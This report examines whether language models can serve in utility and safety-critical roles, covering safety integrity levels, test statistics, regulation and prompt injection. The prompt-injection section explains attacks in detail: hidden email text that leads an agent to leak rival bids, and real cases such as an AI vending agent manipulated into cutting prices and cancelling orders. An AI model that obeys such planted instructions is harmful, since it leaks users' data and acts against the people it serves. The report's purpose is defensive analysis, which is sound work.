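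The November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on code or mathematics by letting it try repeatedly and rewarding the answers that pass an automatic check. This is much harder when success is a matter of opinion or takes months to confirm.

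Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of capabilities. A model that falls short of this standard can still be useful, but someone has to find and correct its mistakes.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80 per cent success with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. The horizons based on METR's measurements were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model that could handle ten-hour benchmark tasks would be limited to tasks of about 18 minutes in the company's real work.

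That ratio is rough, because Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index rather than from direct measurements. The internal figures also come from research and development, which is more open-ended than checking planned outages or searching a pump manual. A utility's routine work may lie between METR's tasks and research and development. CAISO's outage reviews, for example, follow written procedures, but no program can confirm that an agent has found every dangerous combination.

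## What proof would a safety role require?

If CAISO's agent misses a dangerous combination of outages, an analyst may still find it. When the pressure in a tank climbs too high, something has to open the relief valve within seconds, and no analyst is there to catch a failure. Engineers call opening the valve a safety function because it is meant to keep equipment in, or return it to, a state that does not hurt people. They have set numerical targets for such functions for decades, so it is possible to calculate how rarely a language model would have to fail in this role and how much testing it would take to show that.

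### How rarely a safety function may fail

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standard, IEC 61508, which covers safety systems built from electronics and software. The chemical, rail and car industries have their own versions. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and must make a rupture 150 times less likely. The first requirement comes from studying what could go wrong, and the second from deciding how much risk is tolerable.

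The standard sorts the second kind of requirement into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives these limits:

| Level | Function needed less than once a year: failures per demand | Function needed more often, or all the time: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
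| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

A demand is an occasion when the function has to act. If a plant would have a fatal accident every ten years without protection, a SIL 1 function that fails once in 80 demands would reduce that to one every 800 years. A function that works all the time has to be much more reliable than the 1-in-80 figure suggests. Even at SIL 1, it may fail dangerously no more than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

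A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, from the sensor to the valve, so a language model cannot be SIL 2 on its own. A function might be allowed to fail once in 200 demands. If its pressure sensor fails once in 1,000 demands and its valve once in 400, the model connecting them may fail only about once in 670.

Civil aviation has a stricter target for its most serious failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, they calculate that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

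The best model in Google's test of simple questions got about one answer in 45 wrong on a single try. The same failure rate in a relief valve would fall within the SIL 1 band, but a failure rate on one task does not carry over to another.

Meeting the numerical target is only part of the requirement. Valves wear out at random, and an engineer can estimate how often from the records of thousands of similar valves. A software error is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur. The IEC calls this kind of failure systematic, and it is the main reason the levels exist. Each level therefore also sets rules for how engineers specify, write and check the software. In a study of 34 control-system incidents that the IEC cites, the main cause in 44 per cent was a bad specification, so in those cases the system may have worked as specified.

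### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose testers run a model through *n* independent trials and it never fails. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

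*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, after 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails less than once in 100 trials. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000, the entry point for safety integrity level (SIL) 4, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails and they leave the model unchanged, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

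The 95 per cent is the test's minimum chance of catching a model that fails once in 10,000 trials or more often. Such a model has at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure.

At aviation's target, the rule requires impractically long tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long NASA would have to test a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. The expected time to the first failure was 1.14 million years with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A good estimate would require more than one failure.

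Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli used data on six programs to calculate how many bugs engineers would have to remove to reach the target. Finding the last of those bugs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because testing first reveals the bugs that cause frequent failures, and the remaining bugs cause failures less often and take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also point out that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and there was no earlier reason to trust it, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. A tester who wants even odds of a million hours without failure has to test for a million hours, or start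 with strong evidence of some other kind.

A supplier's good record is only weak evidence that its next product will meet its target. Under simple assumptions, if all *n* of its earlier products met their targets, the expected chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or about 86 per cent after five good models in a row.

Testing may still work for more modest reliability targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

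Testers can also run more trials on a language model than on Butler and Finelli's flight computers. The two engineers assumed that a tester could rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If a model takes ten seconds to respond to a simulated emergency, one copy can complete 30,000 trials in three and a half days.

Slower tasks are easier still to test. Butler and Finelli found that a program with ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, but one with a single input an hour would need about 32 years, if each test took a tenth of a second. At ten seconds per test, the hourly program would need about 3,200 years on one copy, or a little over three years on 1,000 copies running in parallel, which is expensive but conceivable. For a model that proposes one pump speed an hour, the number of trials may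 not be the main obstacle, because making those trials valid evidence of reliability is much harder.

### Trials that do not count

A test with no failures is evidence about real use only if each kind of case is as common in the test as in real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability can differ greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knows how to calculate its reliability in one environment from results in another.

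Failures in situations that the tests left out can easily outnumber all others. Suppose a waterworks tests its model 30,000 times on ordinary days without a failure, and storms account for one demand in 100. If the model fails in half of all storms, it will fail about once in 200 demands overall, which is 50 times the rate that the tests appeared to rule out.

This problem affects safety functions more than other software, because they act only when something else has already gone wrong. A function needed once a year would take 30,000 years to encounter 30,000 real demands. Engineers therefore have to invent most of the emergencies, and a simulator contains only those that somebody thought of. In the earlier example of the closed valves, a simulator that didn't model valve positions would have passed every dangerous pump speed.

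Repeating the same cases also adds trials without adding much evidence about new ones. If a tester writes 300 emergencies and runs each one 100 times, that makes 30,000 runs but only 300 different cases. A model that fails the same cases every time, as the strongest one in Google's exam mostly did, could pass all 30,000 runs and still fail on one new emergency in 150. The repeated runs show whether the model is consistent on those 300 emergencies, but they provide little more evidence about other emergencies than 300 single trials would, which is enough to support a failure rate of about one in 100.

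Engineers often don't need to test every case in a mechanical system, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no such continuity. A program may respond correctly at pressures of 6.1 and 6.3 bar but not at 6.2. A language model's response can also depend on the wording of an alarm as well as the number in it, so there are far more cases to test and no safe way to infer the results of the untested ones.

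### When the supplier changes the model

All these calculations assume that the model stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that fixing a bug in a safety-critical program may introduce a worse fault. The only way they see to gain confidence in the fix is to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. A new version of a language model can change every answer, including the correct ones.

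A model that makes one proposal an hour needs almost three and a half years to make 30,000 proposals in real use. If the supplier updates it every month, each version will make only about 720 proposals before it is replaced. Even a perfect record over that month can only support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 240. Some of the evidence from one version probably still applies to the next, but nobody has a good measure of how much.

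Simulated tests are less affected, because the company can repeat them before it accepts an update. It could also insist on a fixed version, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. A fixed version keeps its known faults, though, and a version on the supplier's computers is available only until the supplier retires it.

Engineers already routinely review changes to safety systems. Lundteigen writes that they must check whether a new version of a controller's built-in software, or even a new alarm threshold, could compromise safety, and that they may have to redo the original risk analysis. These checks matter because changes made after the equipment entered service were the main cause of 20 per cent of the 34 incidents in the study that the IEC cites.

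The North American grid also has change-control rules, but an AI update can fall outside them. One of the CIP rules, CIP-010, requires power companies to record how certain systems are configured, including installed software and network ports in use, and to approve changes to that record. Brager points out in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* that a supplier can update a model, and so change the recommendation an operator sees, without changing anything in the record. The update may then never trigger the company's change process.

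Brager proposes that companies begin by listing their AI tools, what each one connects to, and how its output affects the work. Many of these tools will fall outside the CIP rules, which deal with security rather than accuracy. A power company could follow every rule and still have no evidence that this month's model is as reliable as last month's.

### A weak model behind a strong protection

Supporters of bounded use have a good reply to all this, because other equipment can catch the model's mistakes. Take a model that gives a wrong answer once in 100 demands and an independent protection, such as a mechanical relief valve, that fails once in 1,000. Both will fail together once in 100,000 demands:

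1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

Testing also becomes practical. By the rule of three, showing a rate of one in 100,000 directly takes about 300,000 clean trials. The company could instead support the two separate figures with roughly 300 clean trials of the model and 3,000 of the valve.

This multiplication is correct only if the model and the valve fail independently. The general formula multiplies the model's failure rate by the valve's failure rate *when the model has failed*, which may be much higher than one in 1,000. In the worst case, every valve failure happens on a demand that the model has also got wrong. Both then fail together once in 1,000 demands, 100 times as often as the simple calculation suggests. A company that can't show independence can therefore claim no better than one failure in 1,000 demands, which the valve achieves without the model.

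A relief valve has little in common with a language model, which is a good argument for mechanical protection, but the two may still fail from the same cause. For example, an engineer may give the same wrong figure for a pipe's strength to the model and to the technician who sets the valve. An electronic cut-off that uses the model's pressure sensor or power supply shares even more possible causes of failure with it. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping safety functions in separate, simple subsystems, partly because simple systems are easier to check.

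How often the protection has to act also matters. A model that sets a pump speed every hour makes 8,760 decisions a year. If one in 100 is dangerous, the protection has to act about 88 times a year. With one failure in 100,000 decisions overall, it will fail about once in 11 years. Under IEC 61508, a protection that acts this often has to meet the hourly limits, and one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours falls just short of even SIL 1. The company could buy a better protection, or use ordinary range checks to stop most of the bad proposals before they reach it.

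Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1991 draft of British nuclear inspectors' guidance on reactor protection. It did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. Designers who needed a lower failure rate had to add a separate protection. A similar limit would make sense for language models, but it would have to be set at a much higher failure rate until somebody can explain why the models fail when they do.

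### Failing on the same case

A company might use a second model from another supplier as the safeguard. Engineers tried the same idea with ordinary software long before language models. Several teams wrote the same program separately, all the versions ran together, and the system used the majority result.

If the versions fail independently, this works extremely well. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs. At least two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But they show that without independence, a system running once a second could have a failure rate anywhere from zero to about one in 100 per hour.

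Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently in the best-known experiment on the subject, which Butler and Finelli describe. They collected 27 versions of one program and gave all of them the same million inputs. The versions failed on average seven times in 10,000 inputs. At that rate, two independent versions would fail on the same input about once in two million. The programs failed together far more often than that, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99 per cent confidence level. Other researchers later confirmed the result, although there was some debate about how credible these experiments were.

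Programmers who work separately on versions of the same program can still make the same mistake. Littlewood and Strigini add that even versions with nothing in common can fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

Imagine two models that never fail on easy cases but each fail on half of the hard ones, which make up one case in 100. Each model fails once in 200 cases overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 40,000. In fact, both fail on a quarter of the hard cases, or one case in 400. The second model is still useful because it catches half of the first one's mistakes, but it is much less useful than it would be if their failures were independent.

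Most of the models in Google's exam got the same spatial question wrong, which shows that language models share failures too, but one question isn't enough to estimate how often they do. More shared failures are likely because developers train their models on much of the same public text, and many use similar methods. Two products with different names may even run on the same model.

A company can measure the overlap by giving both models the same cases. If each fails once in 100 cases and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in 10,000 cases. Twenty joint failures in that many cases would be a clear warning, but finding none would prove much less. Butler and Finelli describe a system whose separate versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and engineers who then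 assumed independence would rate the system about 300 times safer than it is.

### What regulators and standards accept

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Lundteigen writes that it does not permit AI in safety functions. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from about 2018 by an engineer at the chip maker, says that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and neither recommends nor discourages it at SIL 1. The post also quotes a passage in which AI may support supervisory actions in a separate channel of a system. The two readings differ on whether a company could make a case for AI, but neither makes approval easy.

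Lundteigen's reasons apply closely to language models. Engineers are supposed to check a safety system against a written specification, but what a trained model does depends on its training data. Engineers can't review the model's code line by line for design faults. The standard also favours systems that are simple enough to understand and that behave as specified every time.

Engineers once raised similar objections to programmable controllers. Until the 1980s, they built safety logic from electrical relays, and many distrusted software because they couldn't see how it worked and its faults could stay hidden for years. The first edition of IEC 61508, in 1998, gave them a way to use software, which suggests that a ban on a new technology need not last. But the solution was to simplify the software in ways that are not possible for a large language model. On one controller that Lundteigen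 describes, for example, programmers who write safety functions in a common text-based language aren't even allowed to use loops.

Voting on Part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508 ended on 13 November 2026, and the new edition will clarify how AI fits within the standard's scope, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

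The new edition uses three classes of AI technology. Engineers can develop and check class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified sufficient methods for class III. The 2025 draft of Part 1, described in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers class I software, but covers class II software only together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and excludes class III software. BSI lists the draft of Part 3, which deals with software in more detail, as covering all three classes, so the drafts were not yet consistent.

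A language model that decides when to open a valve seems closest to class III, because no accepted method can show that it will behave as specified. Even class II depends on the extra specification, which is not yet complete. One part of it, a collection of worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) treats how to verify AI subsystems in safety-critical uses as an open question.

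The aviation industry can approve software without proof of its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote the committee behind the guidelines then used for aviation software, which concluded that no available method could reliably estimate the probability of software errors. The guidelines therefore set out good practice and required documentation instead of an error probability. Littlewood and Strigini think this falls far short of the assurance needed. A language model would struggle to meet even this standard, because good practice includes tracing what the software does back to written requirements.

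Railways appear to be starting with AI that assists engineers. iTeh's *Railway Applications* summarises a draft amendment on AI to Europe's standard for railway software. Its listed uses include organising requirements, choosing which tests to run first and drafting documents. In these tasks, AI helps people develop software but does not control a train, and engineers can check the results before anyone relies on them.

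In the United States, NIST is preparing AI guidance for all critical infrastructure sectors. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from April, announced the start of the work. The profile is meant to help operators manage the risks of AI and tell suppliers what they need, including predictable behaviour and equipment that fails safely. Its fairly ambitious examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own, within tested limits, and robots with conventional controllers that take over when something goes wrong. At that stage NIST was still inviting people to join a group that would comment on the work (*AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*). The concept note sets no failure rates, so an operator can't yet use it to decide whether a particular model is good enough.

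The European Union has gone further and made some duties law. Its AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. A system that monitors water pressure to protect the pipes can count as high-risk, but one that only searches the pump manuals would not. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documents, make the system record its actions, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for infrastructure systems.

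For infrastructure, the Act lets suppliers assess their own systems without an outside examiner. A substantial change to a system requires a new assessment, unless the supplier planned the change and documented it in the first assessment. The Act also sets no maximum failure rate. A water company that wanted to have a model control a relief valve would still have to work out how often the valve may fail to open, and then find a way to show that it fails less often than that.

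## Can a model on the open internet withstand hostile content?

Failure rates like those for a relief valve usually describe accidents, but an attacker can deliberately search for the one alarm that a model misreads and then reuse it. Any model that reads web pages, emails or strangers' documents may face such an attacker, even if it only sorts invoices.

### One stream of text

Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything it reads as a single text. Suppose a clerk at a waterworks asks an agent to summarise the day's unread emails. When the agent opens the inbox, the emails are added to the same text as the developer's instructions and the clerk's request, so a sentence in a stranger's email can affect the result just as the clerk's request can.

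Markers in the text show where each part came from, and developers train their models to follow instructions from the developer and the user but not those in an email. This works much of the time, but it is a learned tendency that nothing in the model enforces. An attacker can look for a wording or disguise that the training didn't cover, such as a passage in an email that looks like a new request from the user.

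Databases once had a similar weakness. If a website pasted a visitor's name into a database command, the visitor could type a command instead of a name, and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. Today's language models have no such separate channel. Building one would be hard, because a model has to process an email's meaning to summarise it, and that meaning may include a request.

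### What the attack needs

Suppose one of the clerk's emails comes from a pump supplier that is bidding for a contract. The supplier has added a request below the offer, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to send it the rival bids. The clerk can't see the request, but the agent reads it along with the rest of the email. If the attack works, the agent finds the other bids in the inbox, emails them to the supplier and then writes a normal summary.

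This theft requires the agent to read something an outsider wrote, have access to something worth stealing, and have a way to send it out. If the agent could open only that one email, it would have no rival bids to send. If it could read the whole inbox but not send anything, the worst it could do is write a misleading summary. The clerk might then choose the wrong pump, but the bids would stay private.

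An agent that can delete files or pay invoices can do damage as soon as it follows an outsider's instruction, even if it has no way to send data.

Stopping an agent from sending data is also harder than it sounds. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists several routes besides email. An agent can hide stolen text in the address of an image, which the user's computer then requests from the attacker's server. Any tool that fetches a web page can leak data in the same way. Even a list of permitted sites may not help if it includes a cloud provider's whole domain, because an attacker may be able to rent space there.

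An attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises those inboxes.

### Attacks on real products

In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker steal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2025 and reported that it had affected no customers.

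Developers of the programming assistant Cline used an AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could file on the project's public page. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could take over this agent by putting instructions in a report's title, and could work from there towards the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. Although the agent only sorted bug reports, it was a risk because it was not separated well enough from those keys. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version that installed another program on users' computers.

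OpenAI has attacked its own products to find such flaws. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test on Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. A user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across a planted email in the inbox and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

In a later test, GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI had trained to break into other models, attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the model practised on a simulated copy and then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. An agent that buys chlorine for a waterworks would also need the power to place and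 cancel orders.

Agents used for defence are similarly exposed. The AI Now Institute reports that when people use agents to check whether outside software is safe, attackers can turn those agents against them. The agent has to read the suspicious code, which can contain instructions for it. A utility might give such an agent wide access because the security team uses it, and that access would make a successful attack worse.

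### How often attacks succeed

Much of the evidence comes from public contests. In spring 2025, participants in a contest run by the security company Gray Swan made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. In a later contest, participants had to hide instructions in material that an agent would read and get the agent to conceal its actions from its user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded against all of them, with success rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

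Gray Swan has since turned successful contest attacks into a benchmark, working with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. The version in Anthropic's September 2026 card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models. An attack counts as successful if the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

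| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2 per cent of the time. For most others, the rate was between 24 and 53 per cent. Developers have released newer models since, so these figures describe the models a utility could buy in September.

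Attack success rates also varied widely between kinds of work. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1 per cent of cases when it controlled a computer through the screen, but in only 0.3 per cent when it wrote code. They never succeeded when it called other software tools directly. A utility could reduce its risk by giving the agent a small set of tools instead of a mouse and keyboard.

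Anthropic reports results only for models that contestants had not attacked directly, because people tailor their attacks to the model they are attacking. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that Fable 5.1 faced attacks developed on other models, whereas someone who wanted to rob a particular company would tailor the attack to that company's agent.

OpenAI's figures show that indirect attacks, which reach the model through outside content such as web pages, succeeded dozens of times as often as direct ones. Indirect attacks are the ones that matter for an agent on the web. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resists 99.99 per cent of direct attacks but only 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a similar gap for the previous generation, with about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks succeeding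 and 2.9 to 3.8 per cent of indirect ones.

### The effect of trying again

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87 per cent, 24 attempts would give the attacker an even chance. The formula also applies when an attacker targets many agents. If an email has a 0.1 per cent chance of fooling each agent, sending it to a thousand inboxes again gives a 63 per cent chance of fooling at least one.

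The formula for independent attempts overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed, because some tasks are easy to attack and others resist almost every attempt. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model was controlling a computer through its screen. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. The actual figure was only 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts, and 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. Even so, the risk from repeated attacks was much higher than the single-attempt figure suggests.

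Anthropic argues that real attackers have a harder time than those in its tests, because they don't know exactly how their target works and each failed attempt makes detection more likely. This is a good point about an agent a waterworks has built for itself, but a weaker one about a popular email assistant, because an attacker can buy the same product, practise on it in private and send only the attack that works. GPT-Red prepared its attack on the vending machine in much the same way, although OpenAI also gave it a description of the system.

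### Attackers that learn

Anthropic warns that testing a model against a fixed list of old attacks can make it look safer than it is. Developers therefore also test models against attackers that change their approach after each failure.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on a copy of the second contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. People found a working attack in 13 per cent of the scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84 per cent. Contests among people may therefore greatly understate what an automated attacker can do. OpenAI does not share GPT-Red, but other groups could train something similar.

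Anthropic used an automated attacker from Gray Swan. The attacker learned on earlier Claude models, in the same scenarios that the test later used, and then attacked newer models without further training. A second version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic also ran a browser test with attacks that had worked on an older Claude model. The results for Claude Fable 5.1 vary enormously:

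| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

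The two coding tests used the same model and scenarios, but a better attacker raised the attack success rate from 9 to 57 per cent. Because the rate depends on the attacker as well as the model, it can't be used in a safety calculation the way a valve's failure rate can.

Most of the successful attacks in the coding tests were on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a separate filter that looks for requests related to hacking and hands them to that model. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter handed over about 64 per cent of requests, and every successful attack was on the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

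Fable 5.1 may therefore be much harder to fool than the table suggests, although the filter may also have passed the most dangerous requests to the older model. The distinction hardly matters to customers, because they buy the whole product. One safeguard had weakened another, which a test of the model alone would not have revealed.

The browser result is the most encouraging for open-internet use. But by the rule of three, 110 scenarios without a failure support only the claim that attacks succeed in fewer than about 3 per cent of similar scenarios. The attacks were also not adapted to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards.

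### Training and filters

Training can make a known attack much less effective. An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that fooled models with text that looked like their own reasoning. It worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained against GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities from this training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further significant improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

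Training doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand attacks nobody has tried yet, though, and progress can reverse. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection than before, and that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed comparable setbacks. A company that switches to a more capable model therefore can't assume the new one is harder to fool.

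Filters add a second check. Anthropic's products use one filter to inspect what the agent reads for hidden instructions, and some products use another to inspect what the agent is about to do. Anthropic writes that an attack would have to defeat both independently, but an attack that seems harmless enough to pass one filter may also pass the other.

In the harder coding test, the filter on incoming text stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but it fully protected only two more of the 40 scenarios. Such a filter will probably stop an attacker who sends one email, but not one who can try 200 times. Filters also cost money to run and sometimes block harmless work.

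A system that blocks every attack in a test can still fail against a new one. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) reports that a firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Claude Code with both filters on, and none succeeded. Heaton adds that the researcher Johann Rehberger then devised a different scenario, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts.

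### Asking the user

Agents can also ask for confirmation before they act, as the agent in Atlas does before it completes a purchase or sends an email. If ordinary software enforces the rule, no email goes out without the user's approval, even if an attacker has fooled the model. A user will probably refuse to send a resignation letter to the chief executive, but may approve a routine-looking email to a supplier without noticing that the rival bids are attached.

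OpenAI also advises users to give narrow instructions, because asking an agent to handle all emails as it sees fit leaves more room for manipulation. Narrow instructions make attacks harder but don't rule them out.

For tasks that don't need an account, OpenAI recommends Atlas's logged-out mode. In this mode, the agent works without the user's account credentials (Fortune, 2025). It can compare pump prices on public sites, but it can't read the user's mail or order a pump. This makes the agent much less useful, but the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

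### Designs that limit what an attack can do

Meta turned this idea into a general rule in October 2025, which it calls the Agents Rule of Two. An agent should have no more than two of these three properties in the same session:

- it processes content that outsiders may have written;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

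If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent.

The clerk's email agent has all three properties. The waterworks could stop it from sending anything, and it could still write summaries. Or the waterworks could let it send messages but read only those from colleagues, although a colleague might forward the supplier's email with the hidden text still in it. The rule is easy to check, but many of the tasks people most want to hand over, such as answering their email, need all three.

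The rule also doesn't make every combination of two safe. An agent that reads strangers' text and can act may do harm even without access to secrets, for example by posting false information in the company's name.

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. One receives the user's request but none of the emails, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The other reads the emails but has no tools, and can only return pieces of information, such as a date or a price. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks that information against a set of rules before each action.

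Suppose the clerk asks CaMeL to find the delivery date in the supplier's email and send it to the head engineer. The first model writes a program that reads the email, extracts the date and sends it to the engineer's address. The steps and the recipient are already fixed by the time the second model reads the hidden request for the rival bids. The second model might return the wrong date, but it can't add a step that searches the inbox.

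This protection comes from the structure of the software, so it doesn't weaken when an attacker finds a cleverer wording. It still depends on people writing the rules correctly. It also does little against false information, since a supplier can mislead the clerk by stating the wrong delivery date.

CaMeL makes an agent less flexible. In the researchers' tests, an agent with CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent without it. It performs worst when the right steps depend on what the agent reads, as when the clerk asks the agent to do whatever the head engineer's latest email requires.

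More recent work extends the design to groups of agents that pass tasks to one another. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded in one test. In another, the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than when each had its own safeguards. That is a small loss for an office assistant, but both results come from benchmarks, not a company's daily work.

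### Can anyone solve it completely?

In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote of prompt injection that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That December, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it expected to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive.

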